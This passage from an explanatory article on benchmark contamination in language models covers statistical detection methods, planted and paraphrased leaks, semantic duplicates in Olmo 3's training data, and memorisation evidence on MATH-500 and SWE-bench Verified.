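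InternLM2-Math-7B provides good evidence for this explanation. Its estimated inflation was 39.4 points with MathQA as the reference, but −0.9 with new questions in GSM8K's own format. If it had memorised GSM8K's questions, it should have scored lower on the new ones. Some models also scored lower on GSM8K than their MathQA scores predicted, which contamination can't explain. For Gemma 1.1 2B, the shortfall was 30.6 points. Phi-2's estimate may still include some real inflation, since it scored about 6 points higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

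### Weak points in the reference

*ConStat* measures inflation relative to the reference models, so it misses any inflation that the tested model shares with them. If every reference model had gained 10 points from leaked questions, those points would be built into the curve as a difference in difficulty, and another model with the same gain would appear uncontaminated. Testing each reference model against the others helps find an unusual one. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral 7B v0.1 for this reason, but kept Llama 3 70B and the chat version of Llama 2 70B to avoid false positives. This check cannot reveal a leak that affected all the reference models.

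Even when contamination affects every model, it may not inflate their scores equally. Angulo and colleagues cite a finding that contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in an 8-billion-parameter model as in one with 1 billion. Since larger models usually score higher, their extra inflation could look like a change in difficulty at the upper end of the curve.

Dekoninck and colleagues argue that relative measurements are enough for choosing between models and judging whether a new method is an improvement. These measurements are less useful to someone who needs to know whether a model can do a task at all.

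The reference questions may be easier for the model that wrote them than for other models. That model's expected score on the original benchmark would then be too high, which would hide inflation. For this reason, Dekoninck and colleagues consider their sample-specific results unreliable for GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions. Mislabelled questions are less of a problem. They lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, but the curve can account for this because it allows the difference in difficulty to change with the score. Rewriting questions with a language model can also remove signs of memorisation along with the old wording, as Zhang and colleagues found with questions from before and after a training cutoff.

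### A paired test, question by question

Researchers who lack suitable reference models can compare each question with its own rewrites. Opoku and Banahene wrote two rewrites for each public question and calculated

D = result on the original − average result on the rewrites

where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. D is 1 if the model solves only the original, and 0.5 if it solves the original and one rewrite. Here is an invented set of results for 200 questions:

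| D | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0 | 140 |
| −0.5 | 16 |
| −1 | 8 |

The average of D is 0.04, so the gap is 4 points. The standard deviation is 0.386, and dividing it by √200 gives a standard error of 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero. With 400 questions and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.2 to 7.8 points, and the gap would be barely significant.

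A significant gap could still arise because the rewritten questions are harder. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, reworded them in the same way, and used the resulting gap to estimate the effect of rewording alone. For OLMo-2-7B, which has public training data, the gap was 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on the unseen arithmetic problems, so rewording was enough to account for the whole GSM8K gap.

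The researchers tested five open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and found no significant advantage for the public wording of GSM8K or ARC. The control questions, which the models had not seen, were useful when the researchers changed how the models answered the science questions. Two models then each scored 8.8 points higher on the first wording of the unseen questions than on the rewrites. Each difference was significant on its own, but neither would remain significant after correcting for the five models tested.

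An average can also hide differences that cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that try to stop a contaminated model from using memorised answers. Such a method may suppress too much on some questions and too little on others, yet leave the average score equal to a clean model's. Similarly, if rewording lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on 100 leaked questions but raises it by 3.3 points on 900 others, the overall gap is almost zero.

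A single answer per question is too noisy to reveal this. Hou and colleagues instead sample many answers to each question (50 in one experiment), estimate how often the model solves it, and compare these rates question by question before averaging.

### How many questions are enough?

An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small to detect an advantage. Opoku and Banahene tested for this by altering some of their models' real GSM8K results to create an advantage of a known size. The table shows how often the paired interval detected it.

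| Questions | 2-point advantage | 5-point advantage | 10-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22% | 56% | 95% |
| 400 | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| 800 | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Allowing for difficulty makes detection much harder. When the test also required the gap to exceed the gap on the 60 unseen problems by a safe margin, it detected a 10-point advantage only 5% of the time with 200 public questions. With 800 public and 200 unseen questions, it detected the advantage 58% of the time. The finding of no contamination in the five models is therefore weak evidence against inflation, unless the inflation is very large.

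Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a rough formula for the number of questions that a test needs:

n ≈ (2.49/(αe))²

Here α is the fraction of the benchmark that leaked, and e is the difference between leaked and clean questions on whatever the test measures, in standard deviations. The 2.49 gives an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate. If e is 0.5, the test needs about 2,500 questions when 10% of them leaked and about 620 when 20% leaked.

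The formula was unreliable when it called for few questions. It failed in all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity checks, and they recommend simulating the actual test instead. The general relationship is still useful because it shows why small leaks are hard to find. Small leaks also have little effect on scores. If 10% of a benchmark leaked and the model's accuracy on those questions rose from 70% to 100%, its overall score would rise by only 3 points.

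### Testing many models

Researchers who test many models will flag some by chance, as the olympiad test of 12 models illustrated. With ten models, the Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss.

For their reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It puts the p-values in order and compares the kth smallest with k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and flags that one and all smaller ones. Suppose ten models give these results:

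| Place (k) | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5–10 | all above 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.025–0.050 |

Uncorrected tests would flag four models. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three and Bonferroni flags one. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged models to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many models, but an accusation against a particular developer needs a stricter correction.

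Opoku and Banahene ran a confidence test similar to *PaCoST* on their five models and two benchmarks. Only Phi-3-mini on ARC gave a significant result (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after either correction. The model was also no more accurate on the public wording than on the rewrites, so even if the difference in confidence was real, it hadn't raised the score.

For the 21 models outside their reference group, Dekoninck and colleagues generally highlighted p-values below 1% instead of using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Comparing these models with new questions on four benchmarks took 84 tests, and seven gave a p-value below 1%. Chance alone would produce about one, so most of the seven are probably not false alarms. But they aren't seven separate discoveries, because three come from the leaderboard models, whose GSM8K scores were within 0.2 points of one another and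 which may well derive largely from the same earlier models.

### Scores near 100%

A model's inflation cannot exceed the gap between its clean score and 100%. Among the deliberately contaminated models in *ConStat*, the method significantly overestimated inflation for only three. All three had perfect scores on the leaked questions, so their true inflation could not rise any further.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence about the training data when both scores are near 100%. In Opoku and Banahene's tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 93.8% on the rewrites when it had enough room to finish its answers. Fewer than 30 of the 200 questions gave different results on the two versions, so they used a more cautious interval of 19 points either way.

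High scores can also cause false positives, particularly if the reference benchmark is easier than the original. Suppose the reference models all score 98% or 99% on the reference benchmark, but between 80% and 95% on the original. One point on the reference benchmark then corresponds to as much as 15 points on the original, so the expected score is very uncertain. A new model that is better than all of them can barely score higher on the reference benchmark. It might score 99% there and 98% on the original, and its real skill would look like inflation. This problem especially affects the best current models, because no stronger models exist to extend the curve.

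*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that saturation and contamination together leave most of a benchmark's useful information in its most difficult questions. Researchers could compare scores on those questions alone, provided they use other models' results to choose them. If they instead chose questions that the tested model had failed in their original wording, its score on the rewrites would tend to be higher by chance alone.

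### Is poor generalisation the same as contamination?

Dekoninck and colleagues prefer to define contamination by its effect because the effect is what makes a score unreliable. They also point out that training data from the whole internet probably contains examples of almost any task, so it is hard to say when an example is similar enough to a test question to count as contamination. Their definition covers inflation from choosing models by benchmark score, which a search of the training data would miss. It is also harder to evade, because a developer can defeat many searches for copied text by rewording the questions before training, but a model can only pass a comparison with new questions by doing well on them.

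However, the result depends on the reference. InternLM2-Math-7B counts as heavily contaminated on GSM8K if the reference is MathQA, but as clean if the reference is a set of new GSM8K-style questions. The test also does not identify a cause. Ulurmak and Kurban note that a comparison of scores has to separate exposure from difficulty, prompt sensitivity and differences between model families.

Practice is the most difficult case. A model that has trained on many GSM8K-style problems may do better on GSM8K than on MathQA without having seen any test questions. This can count as benchmark-specific contamination under the performance-based definition, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They would let every model practise the task before comparing them. If all models practised equally in both formats, any remaining difference between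 GSM8K and MathQA would be harder to attribute to format.

That remedy requires access to the models' weights and suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the choice of data can greatly change results on reasoning tasks. MMLU's official training data, for example, focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper instead proposes reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set.

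The performance-based definition can also be too narrow. *The Contamination Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by Bordt and colleagues that leaked test questions have little or no effect on "overtrained" models, which are trained on more text than is computationally efficient for their size, as leading AI systems commonly are. Under Dekoninck and colleagues' definition, such a model would count as clean even if its training data contained the whole benchmark. That may be appropriate for comparing average scores, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model solved a particular problem without having seen it.

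## Contamination that survives rewriting

A rewritten test exposes a leak only if the leak helps a model less on the rewrite than on the original. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model, so the evidence comes from researchers who planted leaks themselves or searched training data that a developer had published.

### A planted leak of known size

For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks that a model cannot reliably solve without leaked information. One task is to select the records whose value reaches a threshold, and the options for the threshold are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private list matches each task's arbitrary key to the right option, and nothing in the task indicates which option that is. The model picks an option, then a program inserts it into ready-made code and runs the code on hidden data. A model that has never seen the list can only guess, so it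 should be right 25% of the time.

Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on database queries written in SQL and on Python functions. For each combination of model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter learned the private matches for half of the tasks and the other learned those for the rest. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not, and both had received the same amount of training. The inflation is the average difference between them:

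**Inflation = average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy with the other adapter)**

Both accuracies come from the same task, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

Singh also rewrote each task in two ways. The paraphrase changed only the wording, while the restructured version renamed the tables or data fields, for example from "score" to "rating".

| Model and language | Inflation, exact tasks | Inflation, paraphrases | Inflation, restructured tasks |
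|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Average | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 |

*Percentage points, from* *LeakScale*.

Comparing the exact tasks with the paraphrases would show an average gap of 6.33 − 6.28 = 0.05 points, less than 1% of the inflation. Comparing them with the restructured tasks would show an average gap of 6.33 − 4.05 = 2.28 points, or 36%. Even this average overstates how reliably the comparison detects the leak, because the gap comes entirely from two of the four combinations. In the other two, the leak helped slightly more on the restructured tasks than on the exact ones.

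The setting is very artificial, however. The key stayed the same in all three versions, so the rewrites didn't change the one thing the model had to recognise. Each match appeared 64 times in the training data, half of them as a lookup without the task. The model also couldn't work out an answer, whereas most benchmark questions can be solved by someone who has never seen them. The size of the effect depends on how strongly Singh applied the adapters and how randomly the models chose their answers, and these settings differed between combinations. There was only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

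Some real questions do resemble these tasks. "When did the first Jaina temples appear?" still contains "Jaina temples" after rewording, and those two words may be enough for a model to recall a memorised date. Arithmetic and programming problems usually contain no such identifying phrase.

### Reworded and translated leaks

The leaked text may be a reworded version of the test questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword test questions until a search for shared word sequences no longer found a match. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. When they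 trained it on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options instead, it still scored 80.9%.

These models had learned to connect one wording with another, so rewording the questions again would probably have revealed little. In the tests of *ConStat*, comparing with rewrites detected none of the four models trained only on reworded GSM8K questions, while comparing with newly written questions detected at least three.

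Developers who train a model on exercises written by another model may accidentally train it on reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on translations of MMLU into seven languages, one at a time, and tested it on the English original. Its score rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish translation, to 71.1% after Chinese and to 65.3% after German. Llama 3 also produced the translations, so the differences between languages may partly reflect how well it translated.

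*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* added growing shares of test questions translated into Arabic to the English training data of four small models, and all four models' English MMLU scores rose steadily. Mistral 7B improved from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Adding the questions also gave the models more training overall, so the leak may not account for the whole improvement. Two tests for memorised English text mostly missed the leak. Scores rose less consistently on XQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Three models scored higher with all the Arabic data than with none, while Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

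Yao and colleagues tested for translated leaks by replacing the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier for a clean model, because the new options may have nothing to do with the subject. A contaminated model may have memorized all four options as correct answers and so choose a wrong one, and the contaminated models in the study did have trouble with the easier version. However, a model that has memorized which answer belongs to which question would not have this trouble.

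The Arabic study instead checked how often a model gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement increased after the leak in all four models, but for Mistral, which had gained the most on MMLU, it rose only from 23.9% to 30.5%. An uncontaminated model that knows the answers will also give the same ones in each language, so agreement is weak evidence of a leak.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

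A semantic duplicate may share neither the wording nor the story of a test question. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string such as 0010110. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training example where the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. A model that has learned the training example could solve the MBPP problem in any wording and with any string.

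The researchers searched for such pairs in about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, comprising a 1% sample of the pre-training text and everything used in later training. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selected the texts closest to each test problem. They used Gemini 3 Flash to identify duplicates among these and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the flagged pairs. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems.

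The most common kind of duplicate was a different problem with the same algorithm, which made up 63% of the classified Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. Paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But the Codeforces figure could be too high. The researchers checked up to 500 training texts for each problem, so even a 1% false alarm rate could give many problems a false duplicate. They compared the first judge with human labels on only 23 Codeforces pairs of each type, which is too few to rule out a rate that low. The second judge should have removed some of these errors. The MBPP figure is less vulnerable to false alarms, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

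The search also found that at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and have since corrected the mistake.

### Gains that spread to unseen questions

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The unseen half provides very well matched new questions because it comes from the same benchmark.

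The clearest results came from MuSR, where the model reads a long murder mystery and decides which of two suspects is guilty. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity. The researchers could therefore make a duplicate by writing a new story from the same tree, either unchanged or with different facts about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training.

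Each benchmark also had a control, a different test of a related ability. The controls were True Detective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training material | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half | Gap between halves | Change on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
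| MuSR, new story from the same facts | 19.8 | 20.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| MuSR, innocent suspect's facts changed | 21.5 | 21.9 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, other Python solutions | 8.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 11.7 |

*Percentage points, calculated from the scores in Spiesberger and colleagues' study.*

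On MuSR, training on duplicates of 125 mysteries raised scores by about 20 points on those mysteries and by just as much on the other 125. A researcher who compared the seen half with new mysteries of the same kind would therefore find no gap. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

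Exact copies of MBPP problems, by contrast, raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and hardly at all on the unseen half, so newly written questions would have exposed this leak easily.

The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to it. Most types of duplicate didn't improve the scores, and one that combined three kinds of rewriting lowered them by more than 8 points on both the seen and "unseen" halves. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the originals.

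It is also unclear how much of the MuSR gain depends on duplication. Training on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were closest to MuSR questions barely changed the score, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that similarity of topic is not enough to raise it. But those texts were not MuSR-style mysteries. A stricter comparison would train on new mysteries from the same program, unrelated to any test question. If those also raised the score by 20 points, the cause would be practice with the task. The equal gains on the two halves suggest this, since knowing the facts and the culprit of a particular case gave the model no extra advantage.

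Which model wrote the worked solutions also mattered. In a separate run on exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, so part of the gain may have come from imitating a better solver.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark's worth of duplicates is far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were real duplicates, so the share of duplicates for a single test problem is

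0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

They then trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, with 500 of them replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 ordinary examples with no duplicates. After ten passes, the contaminated models had these advantages over the clean ones:

| Model | Advantage on seen mysteries | Advantage on unseen mysteries | Difference |
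|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

*Percentage points, from Spiesberger and colleagues.*

The last column shows the gap that an evaluator would attribute to the leak after making a comparison with new mysteries and allowing for any difference in difficulty. This gap is between a quarter and a third of the full advantage on the seen mysteries.

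Exact copies at the same rate were much easier to spot, with Qwen3 scoring 99.2% on the seen mysteries and 65.6% on the unseen ones. Exact copies of MuSR had left almost no gap in the earlier experiment, so its size evidently depends on the details of training as well as on what leaked.

All three advantages on unseen mysteries are statistically significant, but Olmo 3's result is shaky (p = 0.037). After five passes, its contaminated and clean versions did equally well on unseen mysteries. About half of the later difference came from the clean version's drop from 57.4% to 51.0%.

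The "natural" duplication rate may also be unrealistic for MuSR. It comes from short Python exercises, which are common on the web, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Applying the rate to all 125 mysteries made murder mysteries 5% of the training examples. At that rate, duplicates of 2,500 test questions would fill the entire training set. The experiment is good evidence that a modest proportion of duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions, but it does not show that MuSR scores in general are 10 points too high.

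### What a control benchmark can catch

If a model's scores rise on new questions of the same kind as well as on the old ones, researchers need a control benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form. For example, if a model improves greatly on MuSR but not on other tests of deduction from stories, the improvement is probably specific to MuSR.

Unlike researchers running an experiment, outsiders have no scores from before the leak, so they have to estimate the expected score from other models, as *ConStat* does. A difference in format between the two tests can then mislead them, as it did with the Phi models.

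Spiesberger and colleagues' controls were mostly too weak to show that the gains were shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the True Detective control before training, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that starts so close to chance may show no improvement even if its reasoning has become somewhat better. Qwen3's True Detective score did improve modestly when it trained on the realistic mixture with duplicates. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions and has little to do with logic grids. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

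HumanEval was the best-matched control because, like MBPP, it consists of short Python problems, and its results do not support the idea that gains from semantic duplicates stay within one benchmark. Training on other solutions to MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on unseen MBPP problems. The model may have become better at basic Python in general. Some of the training exercises may also have been close to HumanEval problems, which would mean that the control itself was contaminated.

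A control benchmark can miss a leak if the same training data helps with both it and the benchmark being checked. It is most useful when the two require the same skill but are unlikely to share source material.

### Contamination or learning?

It is hard to say here what counts as contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function for the volume of a sphere. The duplicate the researchers found is a one-line function in a C-style language, which would return the wrong volume because such languages round 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers. A programmer who had learned the formula from a textbook would not be accused of cheating, and any large collection of code will contain it.

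Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, which is that developers may no longer be aiming for models that can handle unfamiliar tasks and may instead be trying to include every common task in the training data. If the resulting models are useful, it may not matter how shallowly they generalize.

The researchers accept this objection as valid but make two replies. First, anyone who takes this view should say openly that the test no longer has the strict separation from training data that machine learning traditionally assumes. Second, even a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples perfectly may fail on tasks outside their range. The researchers also warn against using their results to dismiss AI progress, since they consider the gains real, though partly shallow.

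Whether a shallow gain is inflation depends on which unseen questions count as comparable. A company that needs short Python functions can reasonably treat practice on such functions as part of the model's skill, because the model will do better on the next one. But the same kind of practice would mislead someone who reads a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning. Singh's experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, because knowing one key's match doesn't help with any other key.

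### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model the same practice before the test, so they don't have to decide how much practice is fair. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became something any athlete could do.

Fine-tuning each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU from 7 points to 0.5. Fine-tuning each model on about 600,000 mathematics problems reduced their lead on GSM8K from 19 points to 0.5.

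To check that practice could produce such a lead, the researchers compared older models with copies fine-tuned on the task. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups received further training on the task, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making this further training a standard part of benchmarking.

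The remedy should work well against the kind of gain that Olmo 3 showed on MuSR. If every model practised on similar mysteries, a model that had already done so would lose most of its advantage. The remedy would not remove memorised answers, however. Practice on other tasks would not reveal the private matches in *LeakScale* to the other models, so the model that had seen them would stay ahead.

The choice of practice material is another difficulty. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The paper's method uses the benchmark itself as practice material. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each remaining question many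 times without seeing the correct answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving its most common answer to that question.

Before this treatment, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, still scored higher. The paper concludes that much of the reported progress in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

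Training on test questions could distort the scores even without the answers. To check this, the researchers trained models on half of the 500 problems and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. This makes memorisation of particular questions unlikely, but a gain specific to one benchmark can also appear equally on both halves, as happened with MuSR. The method also can't correct for leaked answers, because a memorised answer will probably be the model's most common one, and the training will reinforce it.

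### Which comparison exposes which leak

The table lists the main types of leak with the reference benchmarks that could expose them. It also includes practice with the task because this can produce the same pattern of scores, even if it doesn't count as contamination.

| What the training data contained | Reworded questions | New names and numbers | New questions of the same kind | Control benchmark |
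|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Partly; often half of the inflation or less on GSM8K | Partly; 36 of 57 points on Putnam problems | Usually, but not in one MuSR experiment | Yes |
| Reworded copies | Unlikely; missed all four models trained on reworded GSM8K | Partly, if the answers change | Usually | Yes |
| Translated copies | Unlikely | Partly, if the answers change | Probably | Yes |
| A fact tied to a key or name | Hardly; less than 1% of the inflation in *LeakScale* | Only if the variant needs a different fact | Yes, if they need different facts | Yes |
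| Semantic duplicates | Unlikely | Unlikely, because the method still works | Partly; a quarter to a third of the advantage on MuSR | Only if the gain is shallow; not on MBPP |
| Practice with the task | No | No | No | Only if the practice doesn't help with the control |

*Entries without a figure or a named benchmark are inferences from how each leak works. "Yes" for a control benchmark assumes that it is clean, tests the same ability and is neither too hard nor too easy for the model.*

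## Combining behavioural indicators with direct evidence

A gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks seldom shows why the model does better on one of them. Tests for memorised text can reveal that the model has seen a benchmark, but not how many points this added to its score. An auditor who combines both kinds of evidence can sometimes rule out explanations that neither could rule out alone.

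### Truncated questions: Qwen2.5 on MATH-500

In 2025, researchers reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama 3.1 8B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised the problems, so that almost any training would bring out the answers, or it might be so strong at mathematics that even useless rewards helped.

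One test for memorised problems gives a model only the beginning of each problem and lets it continue. For example, a problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only this opening, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and solved it, while Llama continued with a different question. The table shows how often models completed a problem exactly after seeing 60% of its text.

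| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Exact completions (%), from* *Reasoning or Memorization?*

Predictable wording might explain some completions, since competition problems often use stock phrases. The two AIME rows are the best check on this because they come from the same competition in consecutive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025, which were published after Qwen2.5 came out. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Llama's low scores on the older benchmarks are also evidence against predictable wording as the explanation.

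However, when shown the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and all three models completed between 10% and 17% of the AIME 2025 problems. Short endings are evidently easy to guess, so completing one is weak evidence of exposure.

Given only 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama's figures were 2.4% and 1.0%. Together, these results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. They don't show how much its score was inflated, because a model may reconstruct a question from memory and then work out the answer, and it might have solved the full question anyway.

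Wu and colleagues then tested the strange rewards on new arithmetic problems. They generated problems with up to 20 steps and repeated the reinforcement learning on those with five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They conclude that strong mathematical ability cannot explain the gains on MATH-500.

That conclusion goes too far. The new problems are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, which they did not do on MATH-500. New competition problems would have been a closer control. Qwen also scored much lower when the researchers put questions in its official chat format, and much of its apparent improvement was a return to the score it already had without that format. The completion test is therefore better evidence of contamination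 than the reward experiment.

### Naming faulty files: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a problem report (an "issue") and the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue, and asked which file needed changing.

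OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file in 76% of the tasks. Some issues mention the file, so the researchers also calculated accuracy using only issues with no file paths or import statements.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | o3, all tasks (%) | o3, no path in the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69 | 63 |
| Recent issues, same projects | 217 | 59 | 50 |
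| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 55 | 47 |

*From the charts in* *The SWE-Bench Illusion**, whose text gives somewhat different ranges for the last two rows.*

A high score here does not by itself indicate contamination. A programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, could often name the right file from a bug report, and so could a model that had learned how the project is organised. This knowledge probably explains most of o3's 59% score on recent issues.

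The comparison with recent issues is more informative. Without paths, o3 scored 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on those issues, more than four times the standard error of the difference. It may have memorised which files the fixes changed, but the projects may also have gained files that o3 had never seen, or the recent problems may have been more obscure. The 7-point difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weaker evidence because it could be due to chance, and because engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions.

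The results of Liang and colleagues' second test are harder to explain by knowledge of a project's layout. They deleted the functions that the official fix had changed, showed models the rest of the file, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the models' replacements also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on recent issues. The old, faulty function had also been public, so a model could score well by remembering that version. However, Claude's code was closer to the fixed version on SWE-bench Verified and closer to the faulty one on recent issues. This suggests some memory of the fixes, though a model that solved more of the Verified tasks without remembering the fixes would show the same pattern.

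In a third test, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each change, but not the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. It is unclear how often a model that had not seen the tasks in training would do the same, because a changed passage may be a single predictable line and they did not run this test on recent issues.

### What developers found later

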